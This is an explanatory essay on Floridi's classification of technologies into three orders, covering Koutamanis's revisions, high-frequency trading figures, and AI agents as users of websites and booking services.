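# Floridi's three orders of technology and the place of AI among them

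## The three orders of technology in Floridi's 2013 article

The philosopher Luciano Floridi sorts technologies into three orders by what they stand between. A first-order technology stands between people and nature, as an axe stands between a woodcutter and a log. A second-order technology stands between people and another technology, as a screwdriver stands between a person and a screw. A third-order technology stands between one technology and another and has no human user. Floridi's examples include computer systems that buy and sell shares within thousandths of a second.

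Floridi works on the philosophy of information and digital ethics. He is the founding director of Yale University's Digital Ethics Center and a professor at the University of Bologna, according to his Dartmouth biography, *Luciano Floridi*. He introduced the three orders of technology in *Technology's In-Betweeness* (2013), a five-page editor's letter in *Philosophy & Technology*, and included them in his book *The Fourth Revolution* the following year. The letter reports no study and cites no other literature. Floridi argues from familiar objects and a quick history of technology, so readers have to judge the scheme by how well it fits them.

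### Users and prompters

Floridi begins with a person in sunny Rio de Janeiro. A hat is between the person and the sunshine, sandals are between the person and the beach, and sunglasses are between the person and the bright light. Floridi uses the term "in-betweenness" to mean that a technology always has something on either side of it.

A technology has its user on one side and, on the other, whatever invites its use or makes it possible, for which ordinary language has no settled word. In 2013 Floridi called this the "affordance", conceding that he was stretching a word with other technical meanings, and in his 2014 book he changed it to "prompter". For example, sunshine is the prompter for a hat, and the beach is the prompter for sandals. In these terms, an inventor is someone who can devise an artefact that meets a user's need by taking advantage of an available prompter.

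The basic unit of the scheme is a triple of user, technology and prompter. The middle term is always a technology, and the order depends on what the user and the prompter are.

### First-order technologies

In a first-order technology, the user is human and the prompter is a natural object, process or phenomenon. The pattern is human–technology–nature. Floridi thinks the axe is probably the oldest example, and an axe used for splitting wood is still a first-order technology. So are the plough, the wheel, the hunting bow and nail clippers. An hourglass stands between a person and the regular flow of sand, and a saddle stands between a rider and a horse.

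The order of a technology does not measure how advanced it is. Floridi counts the assault rifle as first-order, although making one takes much other technology, because in use it has human beings on both sides. People can therefore be prompters as well as users, and in that role they are grouped with nature. "First-order technology" also does not simply mean "tool", since a screwdriver is a tool but belongs to the second order.

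Other animals also have first-order technologies, such as sticks and shells that they modify and use to forage, groom, fight and play. Floridi accepts that this finding ended the naive view that only humans make things, but he thinks that stressing the continuity is misleading because the difference in degree is too large, like that between a child's crayoned colouring book and the Sistine Chapel. He prefers to describe humans as the inventors and users of second- and third-order technologies, since other animals do not seem to build second-order ones "in any significant way". He cites no animal research for this claim, and his wording leaves room for exceptions.

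### Second-order technologies and the engine

A second-order technology still has a human user, but its prompter is another technology, so the pattern is human–technology–technology. A screwdriver stands between a person and a screw, and the screw stands between the screwdriver and, say, two pieces of wood. Similarly, the prompter is a lock for a key and a paved road for a car or motorbike.

Floridi is interested in the dependence this pattern creates. A road is useful without cars, but a screw needs a screwdriver. A drill exists because of its drill bits, and nuts are of little use without bolts. This dependence requires specialisation, which requires organisation, so Floridi links the appearance of second-order technologies with more complex forms of social life and with "some kind of civilization". He presents this as a usual association and does not say which came first.

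Floridi calls the engine probably the most important second-order technology. He defines an engine as any technology that provides energy to other technologies, which includes watermills and windmills. Mills turned natural energy into useful motion for centuries, but they had to stay where the water or wind was. On Floridi's account, the industrial revolution spread once engines became portable and people could place them between themselves and the technologies they wanted to drive. The engine ranks so highly because it has many uses. It can power a loom, a pump or a locomotive, while a key does little more than open locks. The engine made the human–technology–technology pattern characteristic of modern life, with its gears, clocks and powered mechanisms.

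The same pattern makes technologies hard to replace. Trains need railways and coal, and cars need petrol stations and oil, and each makes the other harder to give up. Floridi describes the result as both robust and constraining. He gives the example of the floppy disc. A far better disc is useless if the millions of existing drives cannot read it, so at some point it becomes easier to replace the whole system than to improve a part. A country that adopts a technology late can skip this stage because it has no old system to work around. Electric cars, for example, would be easier to introduce in a world that had roads but no petrol cars, but the roads exist because of petrol cars.

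Most household appliances, even new ones, are first- or second-order in conception. Floridi places the refrigerator, the washing machine, the vacuum cleaner, the telephone and the television with its remote control in these two categories because their user is still a person.

### The step to the third order

In a third-order technology, the user is also a technology, so the pattern is technology–technology–technology, with no human at either end.

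An ordinary car is a second-order technology, with a human driver as the user and the road as the prompter. Floridi lists driverless cars as third-order but does not fill in the three places for them. His treatment of the ordinary car suggests that the road remains the prompter and a computer system replaces the driver as the user of the vehicle. The person on board still benefits from the driving but is no longer the user.

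Barcodes are a more ordinary example of third-order technology. Floridi observes that the phrase "machine-readable data" already indicates this, because people print barcodes for scanners rather than for other people. He also includes the systems that run a "smart" house, which monitor the residents' habits and adjust the heating and hot water to suit them.

Floridi describes the change in people's position in terms common in discussions of automation. A person *in the loop* takes part in each decision, a person *on the loop* supervises and can step in, and a person *out of the loop* neither takes part nor supervises. With third-order technologies, people are no longer in the loop, but are either on it or out of it. When they are out of it, they enjoy the technologies or simply rely on them, as consumers who may not even know that the technologies are there.

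Floridi also claims that technology "starts developing exponentially" once technologies become the users of other technologies. He does not say which quantity grows or at what rate, and he gives no figures. Development could plausibly speed up somewhat because a system with no human operator does not have to wait for one, but this does not show that growth would be exponential.

### High-frequency trading as the example

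Floridi's most detailed example is high-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast computers to place large numbers of orders for shares. The systems scan many marketplaces at once, execute millions of orders a second and change strategy within milliseconds. Only computers can work at that speed, so high-frequency trading would not be possible with a human user.

In late 2011 a working group advising the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission described high-frequency trading in similar terms, listing among its attributes the use of algorithms to decide on, start, route or execute each transaction "without human direction". *High-Frequency Trading*, a Congressional Research Service background paper for the US Congress from June 2014, includes this list and also recounts the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then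 quickly recovered. The official investigation concluded that high-frequency trading had not caused the fall but may have made it worse. A supervisor can notice a problem within minutes, but by then the systems have made a very large number of trades.

Floridi wrote in 2013 that high-frequency trading made up three quarters of US share trading by volume. He gave no source, and the figure was probably too high even then. The Congressional Research Service reported estimates from the broker Rosenblatt Securities of up to two-thirds between 2008 and 2011 and perhaps one half afterwards. Press figures varied widely. WatersTechnology's undated comment piece *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* cites two newspaper reports from successive days, one estimating 51 per cent (down from 61 per cent in 2009) and the other 70 per cent.

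*How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (O'Connor, 2025) gives the most recent usable figure, about 45 per cent. This counts high-frequency firms together with non-bank market makers, which stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices. O'Connor is head of market structure for the Americas at the broker Liquidnet. A lower share does not mean less automated trading, since total trading averaged 17.1 billion shares a day in the first eight months of 2025, 47 per cent more than the year before.

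All such figures are estimates, because high-frequency trading has no agreed legal definition and public data do not show which trades belong to it (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026). *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* starts from an unusual set of Nasdaq records, covering 120 stocks in 2009, which shows whether either party to each trade was a high-frequency firm. On average across stocks and days, high-frequency firms took up somebody else's standing offer in 33.1 per cent of the volume and had made the standing offer in 25.0 per cent.

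These two numbers bear directly on Floridi's example, because each includes trades with a high-frequency firm on *both* sides. Such trades therefore made up no more than 25 per cent of volume on average, and trades with a high-frequency firm on at least one side no more than about 58 per cent. The averages weight quiet and busy stocks equally, and high-frequency firms favour busy ones, so their share of total volume across the stocks may have been higher. Even so, a large part of high-frequency trading is with people or firms that are not high-frequency traders.

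That trader may still be using a machine. Pension funds and other large investors also place orders through algorithms and automatic routing systems, which the Congressional Research Service describes as hard to tell apart from high-frequency trading. The share of high-frequency trading is a poor measure of how much of the market has become third-order, because it leaves out automated trades by slower participants and includes trades in which a person may have placed the order on the other side.

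People also still set the conditions under which the systems trade. In July 2017 the Amex exchange, with the approval of the US securities regulator, introduced a delay of 700 millionths of a second for messages travelling to the exchange and back. Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that high-frequency trading in the affected stocks then fell by 2.8 per cent among firms taking up offers and by 4.6 per cent among firms making them. People can thus be out of the loop in Floridi's sense, as the exchange's staff were in individual trades, and still influence how the loop works.

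### Computers as the engines of the third order

Floridi calls information and communication technologies (ICTs) the ultimate third-order technology. He says the computer is to third-order technology what the engine is to second-order technology, and suggests that the expression "search engine" is a reminder of this parallel.

An engine supplies energy to other devices, and a person decides what to do with it. A computer processes data, and Floridi reasons that a technology that can process data autonomously can control its own behaviour. It can therefore take the place that a human holds in the second order. Like the portable engine, the computer is general-purpose, and people can use one to connect almost any two other technologies, such as a lock and a motor or a thermometer and a boiler.

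Floridi concludes that we can already conceive of a fully automated system of computers that exists and even grows without human interaction, whereas nobody could imagine a world of mechanical engines that kept working after the last human had left the earth. He mentions projects for 3D printers that would assemble themselves and use lunar resources to build a colony on the Moon, and admits that they may sound futuristic. His claim is about what is possible in principle. He sets no date and does not examine what a fully automated system would need to repair itself or maintain its power supply.

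The article has no separate category for artificial intelligence and does not use the term. Floridi writes about ICTs, driverless cars and "autonomous agents", which, he says, no longer need to be human. In the 2013 scheme, an AI system is one more ICT, and its place depends, as with any other technology, on what is using it and what it is used on. The distinction between the article's examples and AI has since become less clear. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) describes trading algorithms that execute trades independently and increasingly rely on AI to do so. Under Floridi's scheme, such algorithms were already third-order when they followed much simpler rules.

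### Hyperhistory

Floridi connects the third order to *hyperhistory*, which he defines as the stage of human development at which third-order technological relations become necessary for development, innovation and welfare. He believes that this stage has begun, and offers examples such as barcodes and automated trading as further evidence.

Floridi explains the word "hyperhistory" by contrast with "prehistory" and "history" in *Hyperhistory, the Emergence of the MASs, and the Design of Infraethics*, an essay largely about politics (MASs are multi-agent systems, such as states and international organisations). Prehistoric societies have no information and communication technologies (ICTs). Historical societies have had them since the invention of writing some six thousand years ago and use them to record and transmit data, but depend mainly on other technologies, above all those that provide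 energy and primary resources. In hyperhistorical societies, ICTs also *process* data, increasingly on their own, and people's welfare depends on that processing.

Prehistory, history and hyperhistory are ways of living, not periods, so all three can coexist. Floridi points to reports of uncontacted tribes in the Amazon who still live prehistorically. In his view, most people live historically, and only some have crossed into hyperhistory. He proposes a grim test: only a hyperhistorical society can be vitally threatened by a cyber attack.

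The two definitions of hyperhistory differ slightly. The 2013 article's criterion is dependence on technologies that use other technologies, while the essay's is dependence on ICTs that process data, which people often operate. A hospital that cannot function without its computers meets the essay's criterion even if a doctor reads every result, but it meets the 2013 criterion only if some of those computers also work with one another unattended. In practice, a society that depends heavily on one kind of technology will probably depend on the other. Neither criterion requires third-order technologies to outnumber the rest, because both concern which technologies a society cannot do without. People in a hyperhistorical society still use axes and screwdrivers.

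### Two claims about the scheme

Floridi makes two general claims for his classification near the end of the article. The first is that the order of an artefact depends on the context of its use. He works through three artefacts, each of which can belong to any of the orders:

| Artefact | First-order use | Second-order use | Third-order use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Between a person and that person's time | Between a person and a pressure cooker | Between a computer and a scheduled task |
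| Scissors | Between a person and the stem of a rose | Between a person and a piece of paper | Between a robot and a piece of cloth in a factory |
| Computer | Between a person and the water level in a reservoir | Between a person and another computer | Between two other computers |

Whether a computer is a third-order technology therefore depends on what it is doing and for whom. The last row of Floridi's examples puts the computer in all three columns, so when he calls ICTs the ultimate third-order technology, he must mean the role for which they are especially suited. He argues that this dependence on context does not make the distinction less cogent and shows only that people need to apply it carefully.

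Floridi also claims that the scheme is "both sound and complete". He borrows both terms from logic but explains only completeness, by which he means that there is no fourth-order technology. He grants that a chain of technologies acting on technologies can be any length, but says that any such chain reduces to a series of triples, each of the first, second or third order.

Floridi gives no worked example, but suppose a person uses a phone to instruct a control box at home, and the box switches on a boiler. This chain has four members, which form two overlapping triples. Person–phone–box is second-order, because a person uses one technology to act on another. Phone–box–boiler is third-order. If the boiler then starts a pump, that adds another third-order triple, box–boiler–pump. Each further device at the end of the chain adds one more.

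## The 2014 book and tests of the classification, 2014–2023

Floridi reworked the article for the second chapter of *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), a book for general readers. An authorised Arabic translation, *الثورة الرابعة*, appeared in 2017. He kept the definitions of the three orders and most of the examples, but replaced the term "affordance", drew each pattern as a diagram and added an explanation of how the members of a triple connect.

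### "Prompter" and other changes

The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the possibilities for action that an environment offers an animal. A step, for example, affords both climbing and falling. In the 2013 article, Floridi called the sunshine an affordance for the hat, but he later came to think this was backwards. He explains in an endnote to the book that the hat affords protection from the sun. He chose "prompter" instead because the word was new to the philosophy of technology and paired well with "user".

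Alexander Koutamanis (2023), in *Technologies, Inbetweenness and Affordances*, agrees with the change and explains how the two ideas fit together. A person notices that the light is uncomfortably bright and that a hat would give shade, and this match prompts them to put on the hat. Koutamanis, who works in the architecture faculty at Delft University of Technology, wants designers to be able to break a building or machine down into its connected technologies.

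Koutamanis describes the book's version as "practically identical" to the article apart from the new term and the diagrams. This is true of the definitions, but Floridi also added material on people's place in the third order. He notes that Aristotle called slaves living tools, and that slaves could put their masters out of the loop much as machines do now. The user in such a household was still a human being, whom the master merely counted as a tool.

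Floridi also points out that people often act as the link between devices that cannot communicate with each other. A driver, for example, turns the steering wheel according to a satellite navigation system's directions. The three patterns leave out cases like this, where a person stands between two technologies, because their middle term is always a technology. Floridi treats this arrangement as temporary and expects the "Internet of things", in which everyday devices exchange data directly, to take people out of the middle. He names the lack of common standards as one of the main obstacles.

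### Interfaces and protocols

A triple has two connections, one on each side of the technology in the middle. Floridi calls the connection with the user the "user interface" and the connection with the prompter the "protocol", which strictly means a set of rules for transmitting data. He compares the pair to the two faces of the Roman god Janus.

The handle of an axe is its interface, and the blade and the manner of striking make up its protocol. The woodcutter has access to both and can sharpen the blade when needed. Someone with a screwdriver also has to pay attention to the protocol, because a slotted tip does not fit every screw. In a car with a manual gearbox, however, the driver handles only a gear lever and a clutch pedal. The protocol is how the engine acts on the rest of the drive system, and drivers can ignore it until something breaks, when they usually need a mechanic. Floridi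 thinks this is why people now say "interface" when they mean only the user's side.

The third order has no person on the user's side either. Floridi's example is the modem, which turns a computer's digital data into an analogue signal for a telephone line. A modem at the other end turns the signal back into data. The two modems first exchange signals to settle how they will communicate, a step called a handshake that involves no person. Floridi therefore interprets the whole connection between the two computers as a set of protocols.

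A screwdriver can illustrate the same point without electronics. The first row below shows how Koutamanis labels each connection in the chain from a person to a piece of wood. The second row replaces the person with a robot.

| User | User to screwdriver | Screwdriver to screw | Screw to wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Interface | Protocol | Protocol |
| Robot | Protocol | Protocol | Protocol |

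When a robot uses a screwdriver in place of a person, only the grip changes. Koutamanis notes that an interface has to suit hands of various sizes and different ways of holding the tool. A robot needs only a secure fit and could do without the handle. With the robot as its user, the screwdriver is a third-order technology (if the screw is the prompter), and it has protocols and no interface. This classification applies to the screwdriver only in that use. Similarly, a technician who changes a modem's settings is using an interface, because the modem then has a human user.

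Protocols also differ in how much variation they tolerate. Only a few kinds of tip fit a screw, while a ball will roll on almost any flat surface. Koutamanis argues that a tolerant protocol takes more skill to control, which is why people learn to use a screwdriver more easily than to play football. On that reasoning, strict protocols should be the easiest to automate, which may be why barcodes and modems are clear examples of the third order.

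### Koutamanis's revision

Koutamanis changes Floridi's diagrams in two ways. Every chain must extend to the environment, and a technology can merge with whichever side it is firmly attached to. Sunglasses merge with the wearer, who hardly notices them. A road merges with the ground and disappears if the mountain beneath it subsides.

A description that includes the environment captures technologies that a shorter one would miss. A diagram that stops at the screw looks the same whether the screw goes into a tree trunk or a car door panel. In the door, the screw enters an expanding anchor, which may need its own hole, so the chain is longer. The environment can also prevent a technology from working. Fabric may prompt the use of scissors, but a tailor cannot cut it properly in a badly lit room.

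Floridi used the drill and its bits to illustrate the dependence between second-order and first-order technologies. Koutamanis thinks the drill and bit should probably count as a single technology, because the bit stays part of the drill, whereas a screw stays in the wood. The drill would then be a first-order technology instead of a second-order one. Koutamanis adds that Floridi treats the assault rifle as one technology despite its many parts.

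This argument is persuasive about the bit, but the drill's order also depends on what it drills. Floridi counts paper as a technology, so a plaster wall must be one as well. By his definitions, a drill with its bit would be first-order when used on a tree trunk and second-order when used on a wall.

The disagreement over scissors is more fundamental. Floridi holds that scissors can belong to any of the three orders, and are third-order when a robot cuts cloth with them. Koutamanis objects that this lumps together different tools, such as pruning shears for stems and tailor's scissors for fabric. For Koutamanis, scissors in general are first-order, and specialised kinds for paper or fabric are second-order. Koutamanis argues that neither becomes third-order when a robot uses it, because the robot is the third-order technology.

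Floridi's definition leads to almost the reverse of Koutamanis's conclusion. In the triple robot–scissors–cloth, the scissors have a technology on each side, which is all that the third order requires, so they are third-order. If a factory worker operates the robot, the robot is in the middle of the triple worker–robot–scissors and is therefore second-order.

This is because Koutamanis understands the third order differently, summarising Floridi's third-order technologies as those that "remove or replace humanity from the loop". The robot replaces a person, although the scissors' function is unchanged.

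Koutamanis applies the same idea to the automatic gearbox, "a third-order technology that replaces the user and eliminates the interface". In a manual car, the driver decides when to change gear and works the lever and clutch. An automatic gearbox changes gear by itself, through protocols that connect it with the engine and the wheels. The driver still steers and accelerates, so a car can contain a third-order technology and remain second-order as a whole.

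Floridi's definition is useful for classifying a technology by what it stands between, and Koutamanis's for identifying the device that has taken over somebody's task, which is usually what people want to know about automation. But the two definitions can apply "third-order" to different objects in the same factory, so anyone who uses the term needs to say which definition they mean.

The automatic gearbox also counts against Floridi's view that third-order technology needs the autonomous processing that ICTs have made possible, because it was on sale decades before cars had computers.

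### The missing fourth pattern

Koutamanis accepts Floridi's claim that every chain of technologies reduces to triples of the three orders. Neither of them discusses a combination that the definitions leave out, and the objection here is not theirs. If users are either people or technologies, and prompters are either natural or technological, there are four possible patterns:

| User | Natural prompter | Technological prompter |
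|---|---|---|
| Human | First-order: a person splits a log with an axe | Second-order: a person turns a screw with a screwdriver |
| Technology | No order: a guidance computer ploughs soil with a driverless tractor | Third-order: a computer exchanges data with another computer through a modem |

The tractor fits the pattern technology–technology–nature, which none of the three definitions covers. Treating farmland as partly artificial, because people have drained and fertilised it for generations, does not solve the problem. A plough used by a farmer would then be second-order, but Floridi lists it as first-order. The argument also fails for his example of machines that build a colony out of lunar resources, because nobody has cultivated the Moon.

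In an endnote to the book, Floridi argues that his classification is complete however long a chain of technologies becomes. He compares technologies with languages. A metalanguage is a language for talking about another language. People can talk about the metalanguage too, but this requires no further category, because each step is again a pair of a language and a metalanguage.

The comparison supports the claim that a chain does not need a new order just because it is longer, but it does not show that three patterns are enough. Any language can be on either side of the pair, so every step fits, whereas the ends of a technological triple are of different kinds, and some combinations match none of the three patterns.

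One such combination appears in Floridi's own example of the screwdriver. The full chain is person–screwdriver–screw–wood, which breaks into two triples:

- **Person–screwdriver–screw** is second-order, as Floridi intends.
- **Screwdriver–screw–wood** has a screwdriver in the user's place.

Neither way of classifying the wood in screwdriver–screw–wood gives the result Floridi wants from the scheme. If the wood counts as natural, as it does when somebody splits it with an axe, the triple is another case of technology–technology–nature. If the wood consists of sawn and planed boards, it is arguably a technology, like the paper in the scissors example, and the triple is then third-order even though a person is holding the screwdriver and is in the loop.

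The problem arises in any chain that runs from a person through two or more technologies to something natural. A chain with *n* technologies breaks into *n* triples. The triple at the person's end is second-order, the triple at the natural end has the missing pattern, and the *n* − 2 triples between them are third-order. For example, a person may press a switch that starts a motor, which drives a pump in a river. Person–switch–motor is second-order and switch–motor–pump is third-order, but motor–pump–river has no order.

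A defender of the scheme could reply that a screwdriver does not *use* anything. This reply has some support in the 2013 article, where Floridi describes third-order technologies as "autonomous users of other technologies". If only something that acts autonomously can be a user, the person is the only user in the screwdriver chain, and turning a screw by hand involves no third-order technology.

This restriction is reasonable, but Floridi would have to give up the claim that chains can *always* be reduced to triples of the three orders. If a screwdriver cannot be a user, then screwdriver–screw–wood is not a triple in his sense, and the analysis no longer includes the wood.

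Koutamanis's merging can bring the wood back into the description in more than one way. If the screwdriver and screw count as one technology, that technology stands between a person and the wood and is first-order. If the screw counts as part of the wood, the prompter still contains a technology, so the screwdriver is second-order. Koutamanis prefers the second-order description because the screw stays in the wood. That is sensible, but it is a judgement about screws that does not follow from cutting the chain into triples.

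Restricting users to autonomous ones also does not help classify the tractor, because its guidance computer steers without a person and so still counts as a user. The simplest repair would be to define the third order as any technology that another technology uses, whether the prompter is a machine or a field. This would keep the feature that Floridi stresses most, the absence of a human user, but drop the requirement that the prompter be a technology too. Combined with the restriction to autonomous users, this definition would place the tractor in the third order and keep the hand-turned screw out of it.

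A separate problem is that Floridi counts the assault rifle as first-order, although human–technology–human does not fit his definition of the first-order pattern. Koutamanis makes sense of the example by treating people and other animals as part of the environment. This limits the number of patterns but puts shooting a person in the same category as splitting a log.

If people instead count as a third kind of prompter, alongside nature and technology, there are six patterns, including technology–technology–human, as when an automatic system fires a gun at somebody. Distinguishing people from natural prompters such as logs matters to anyone concerned with who gets hurt, though an engineer who wants to know which devices depend on which can ignore the difference.

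### Comparison with Don Ihde

The American philosopher Don Ihde had already proposed a classification based on how people experience technology. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material*, summarise his four relations:

- **Embodiment:** a person experiences the world through the technology, as with glasses.
- **Hermeneutic:** a person reads the technology to learn about the world, as with a thermometer or a map.
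- **Alterity:** a person deals with the technology almost as if it were somebody else, as with a cash machine or a robot.
- **Background:** the technology shapes a person's surroundings without attracting attention, as central heating and thermostats do.

Ihde's distinctions do not correspond to Floridi's. Ihde puts glasses and a thermometer under different relations, but both are first-order in Floridi's scheme when they stand between a person and something natural.

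The two classifications are most alike in how they treat the thermostat. Ihde places it in the background, and Floridi's third-order examples include the heating controls of a smart house. In both cases people rely on a technology they seldom think about. But the thermostat is third-order for Floridi because it operates a boiler, which it would do even in an empty house, whereas it is in the background for Ihde because somebody lives in the warmth it maintains. A refrigerator humming unnoticed in the kitchen also seems to fit Ihde's background relation, but Floridi counts it as first- or second-order.

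Ihde's relations always include a person, so they have no obvious place for two computers that trade shares with each other. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek later added further relations, including one that Benjamin and colleagues call "composite", in which a device records something people cannot perceive, as a camera does with an extremely long exposure, and a person interprets the result. Composite relations allow for a technology directed at the natural world, which Floridi's third order leaves out, but they still require a person to experience the outcome.

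Near the end of the 2013 article, Floridi asks how third-order technologies relate to the people who benefit from them without using them. He answers that these technologies create a new space outside the loop, such as cyberspace, where people increasingly live. He compares this arrangement to a house with separate stairs and corridors for servants, whose unseen work keeps the household running. The question is close to Ihde's subject, but the three patterns do not capture this relation, because the beneficiary of a third-order technology is not part of its triple.

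## AI systems as users of other technologies, 2020–2026

In a 2013 article, Floridi described third-order technologies as autonomous users of other technologies but did not explain what makes a machine a user. His later work on how AI can act without a mind suggests an answer.

### Agency without intelligence

In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2020), Floridi describes AI as a "divorce" between agency and intelligence. By agency he means the ability to solve problems successfully, which in his view no longer requires intelligence.

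Floridi explained the idea with dirty dishes in a 2025 interview with Public Seminar. A visitor who finds clean dishes cannot tell whether a person or a dishwasher washed them, and clean dishes are not evidence that the two work in the same way. He also imagined a person watching an AI system assemble a million-piece puzzle on a transparent screen. The person sees a picture emerge and assumes that the system recognises it, but on the system's side all the pieces are white, and it only matches their shapes.

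Floridi applied this view to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the 2023 article *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. A 2025 article with the same main title defends the "multiple realisability of agency", the thesis that very different kinds of things can be agents.

Both articles preceded the book *La differenza fondamentale* (2025), which appeared in Spanish as *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026). In the book, Floridi predicts that people will come to use "AI" as they now use "HP", since nobody looks for hooves or a mane when judging an engine's horsepower. According to *Artificial Agency* (2026), a review in the Italian medical magazine Gyneco AOGOI, the central chapter classifies several forms of agency and places AI among them. A system qualifies as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an immediate outside cause,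 and can adapt the rules by which it does so. It does not need consciousness or intentions.

The three orders of technology require only that a machine can act. They do not depend on the claim that AI has no intelligence, which many people would dispute. Someone who believes that language models understand what they write can still accept that these models use other technologies.

### Enveloping

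A machine that acts without understanding needs suitable surroundings. Floridi uses the engineers' term "enveloping" for shaping an environment so that machines can succeed in it. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to an online discussion of his 2023 book on AI ethics illustrates this with the dishwasher, which works well because it operates inside a closed box designed around it. A robot that washed dishes by hand at an ordinary sink would need much more skill.

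The 2020 article lists this adaptation of the environment to AI among the developments Floridi expected. He also expected difficult problems, which require skill, to be translated into complex ones, which require computing power. Enveloping often makes that translation possible.

The barcode, one of Floridi's 2013 examples of third-order technology, already fits the description. The manufacturer prints a code on a tin of soup for a scanner to read, so the scanner does not have to recognise the tin itself.

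### A user for the third order

If agency does not require understanding, a machine can take the human user's place, and this is what the third order needs.

The link is inferred from two separate parts of Floridi's work, and he does not seem to make it himself. None of the book's seventeen chapter titles refers to the three orders, and his 2025 paper on websites for AI agents never mentions third-order technology. He comes closest in the book's first chapter, where he says that AI can control other systems autonomously.

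Agency in Floridi's sense is enough to make a technology a user, but requiring it would exclude some of the simplest cases in his scheme. One of his own examples of a user is a simple barcode scanner, which would fail his test for an agent because it follows fixed rules and so is not adaptable.

AI agents greatly extend the range of technologies a machine can use. A scanner reads barcodes and little else, while an AI agent can operate much of the software written for human users. This difference resembles Floridi's earlier contrast between a key and an engine.

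A language model by itself only produces text. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), the philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros describe the additions that turn it into something like an agent. Stored notes serve as its memory, and instructions make it plan its work and check the results. Tools let it run code, search the web or operate a browser. The surrounding software carries out parts of the model's text as commands and returns the results as text, which the model uses to produce the next command.

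### Websites for people and for agents

Most websites are interfaces in Floridi's sense, because their designers expected human visitors. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that some sites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to test whether a visitor is human. An AI agent that visits such a site is trying to use a technology whose designers meant to keep machines out.

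In *Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)*, Floridi, Buttaboni and colleagues (2025) propose adapting websites to AI agents, much as companies already adapt them to search engines. They argue that AI succeeds when people structure the environment well around its "mindless agency". Adapting websites in this way applies enveloping to the web.

Several of their methods replace what a person would interpret with something a program can read directly. A site can label a number as a price in a standard data format, so an agent does not have to infer this from the layout. It can also provide an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or actions from another. Despite its name, an API between two programs is a protocol in Floridi's terms. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives models a common way to find and operate such tools.

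Floridi and colleagues expect a virtuous cycle, in which more agents give site owners more reason to adapt their sites, and better-adapted sites make agents more useful. Floridi described a similar mutual dependence between cars and petrol stations, and this one could be just as hard to undo.

With search engines, people still decide how to promote a page, and a person reads the results. Floridi and colleagues warn that AI systems may come to write content for other AI systems with little or no human involvement. The person at the end might then receive a single confident recommendation instead of a range of results to compare.

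Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) tested whether such changes help in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*. They built two versions of one online shop with the same products, prices and stock. The ordinary version kept its product data inside the code that draws the page. The agent-ready version also offered the data in standard files, labelled its buttons with product names and stock levels, and added dates and supporting evidence. Agents based on three language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) each attempted five tasks on both versions, repeating each task ten times per version, which made 300 runs in total.

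| Result | Ordinary shop | Agent-ready shop |
|---|---|---|
| Met all main requirements | 74 of 150 runs (49.3%) | 134 of 150 runs (89.3%) |
| Achieved the main aim with flaws | 43 runs | 3 runs |
| Failed | 33 runs | 13 runs |
| Average number of steps | 9.31 | 6.49 |

Agents could often use the ordinary shop site, but they tended to find the right page and then miss some of the details. If partial successes are counted, the success rate rose from 78 per cent on the ordinary site to 91.3 per cent, a much smaller gain than for full success alone. The rate of full success rose from 23 to 100 per cent for extracting product details and from 17 to 93 per cent for comparing products. For a task with several simultaneous constraints and another about shop policy, the improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

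The agent-ready shop combined all the changes, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Elnaffar and Rashidi call it a proof of concept and advise against generalising to other sites. Ten attempts at one task are also less informative than attempts at ten different tasks. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help. Some errors persisted even when the necessary information was clearly labelled, so enveloping did not make up for every weakness in the models.

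The experiment shows that one page can serve as both an interface and a protocol. A shopper sees a button labelled "Add to cart", and the agent reads the product number and stock level attached to it. Bandara and colleagues would separate the two functions, with pages for people and a version of the content for agents, at least during a transition.

### Booking a train

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent for a train that reaches Bologna before ten and costs less than fifty euros. The agent searches a booking service, compares the trains, selects one and enters the traveller's details. The booking service requests a seat from the railway's ticketing system, which reserves it and issues the ticket. This chain has four members and therefore two triples:

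| User | Technology in the middle | Prompter | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | AI agent | Booking service | Second |
| AI agent | Booking service | Ticketing system | Third |

For the traveller, the agent is a second-order technology. Within the task, the agent is the user and the booking service is the third-order technology. The agent would itself be third-order if another agent, perhaps one planning the whole holiday, gave it the job of finding a train.

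Koutamanis would probably classify the agent as third-order from the start, because it replaces a person. Under Floridi's definition, the booking service's role has also changed. If the traveller had used the service directly, it would have been second-order, with an interface on the traveller's side, but now it has a protocol on that side.

If only autonomous technologies can be users, as the example of the hand-turned screwdriver suggested, the agent qualifies as a user but a web browser does not. The agent selects the train, even though the traveller set the conditions, while a browser only passes on the traveller's clicks. When a traveller books without an agent, browser–booking service–ticketing system would therefore look like a third-order triple without being one.

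Payment requires further connections between machines. Floridi and colleagues explain that when a similar agent books flights, the website has to verify the agent's authority to use the traveller's card details. The bank then has to confirm that the agent may start the transaction. The traveller could also ask to approve the purchase first. This would return one decision to a person, but the agent would still operate the booking service and both triples would stay the same.

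### The dispute over AI agency

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents. In their view, an agent must produce or maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality), have goals or standards that arise from its own existence (normativity), and be the source of its interaction with the environment (interactional asymmetry).

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive, and it controls its own movement. A language model depends on people to maintain it, its developers set the goals of its training, and it does nothing until it receives a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a language model partly meets the third condition when its own output guides its next steps, especially with additions that let it plan and use tools.

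They conclude that language models are automata, which carry out operations without supervision but do not perform actions of their own. They would reverse Floridi's phrase and call the models "(collective) intelligence without agency", because the models draw on the knowledge in a vast amount of human writing.

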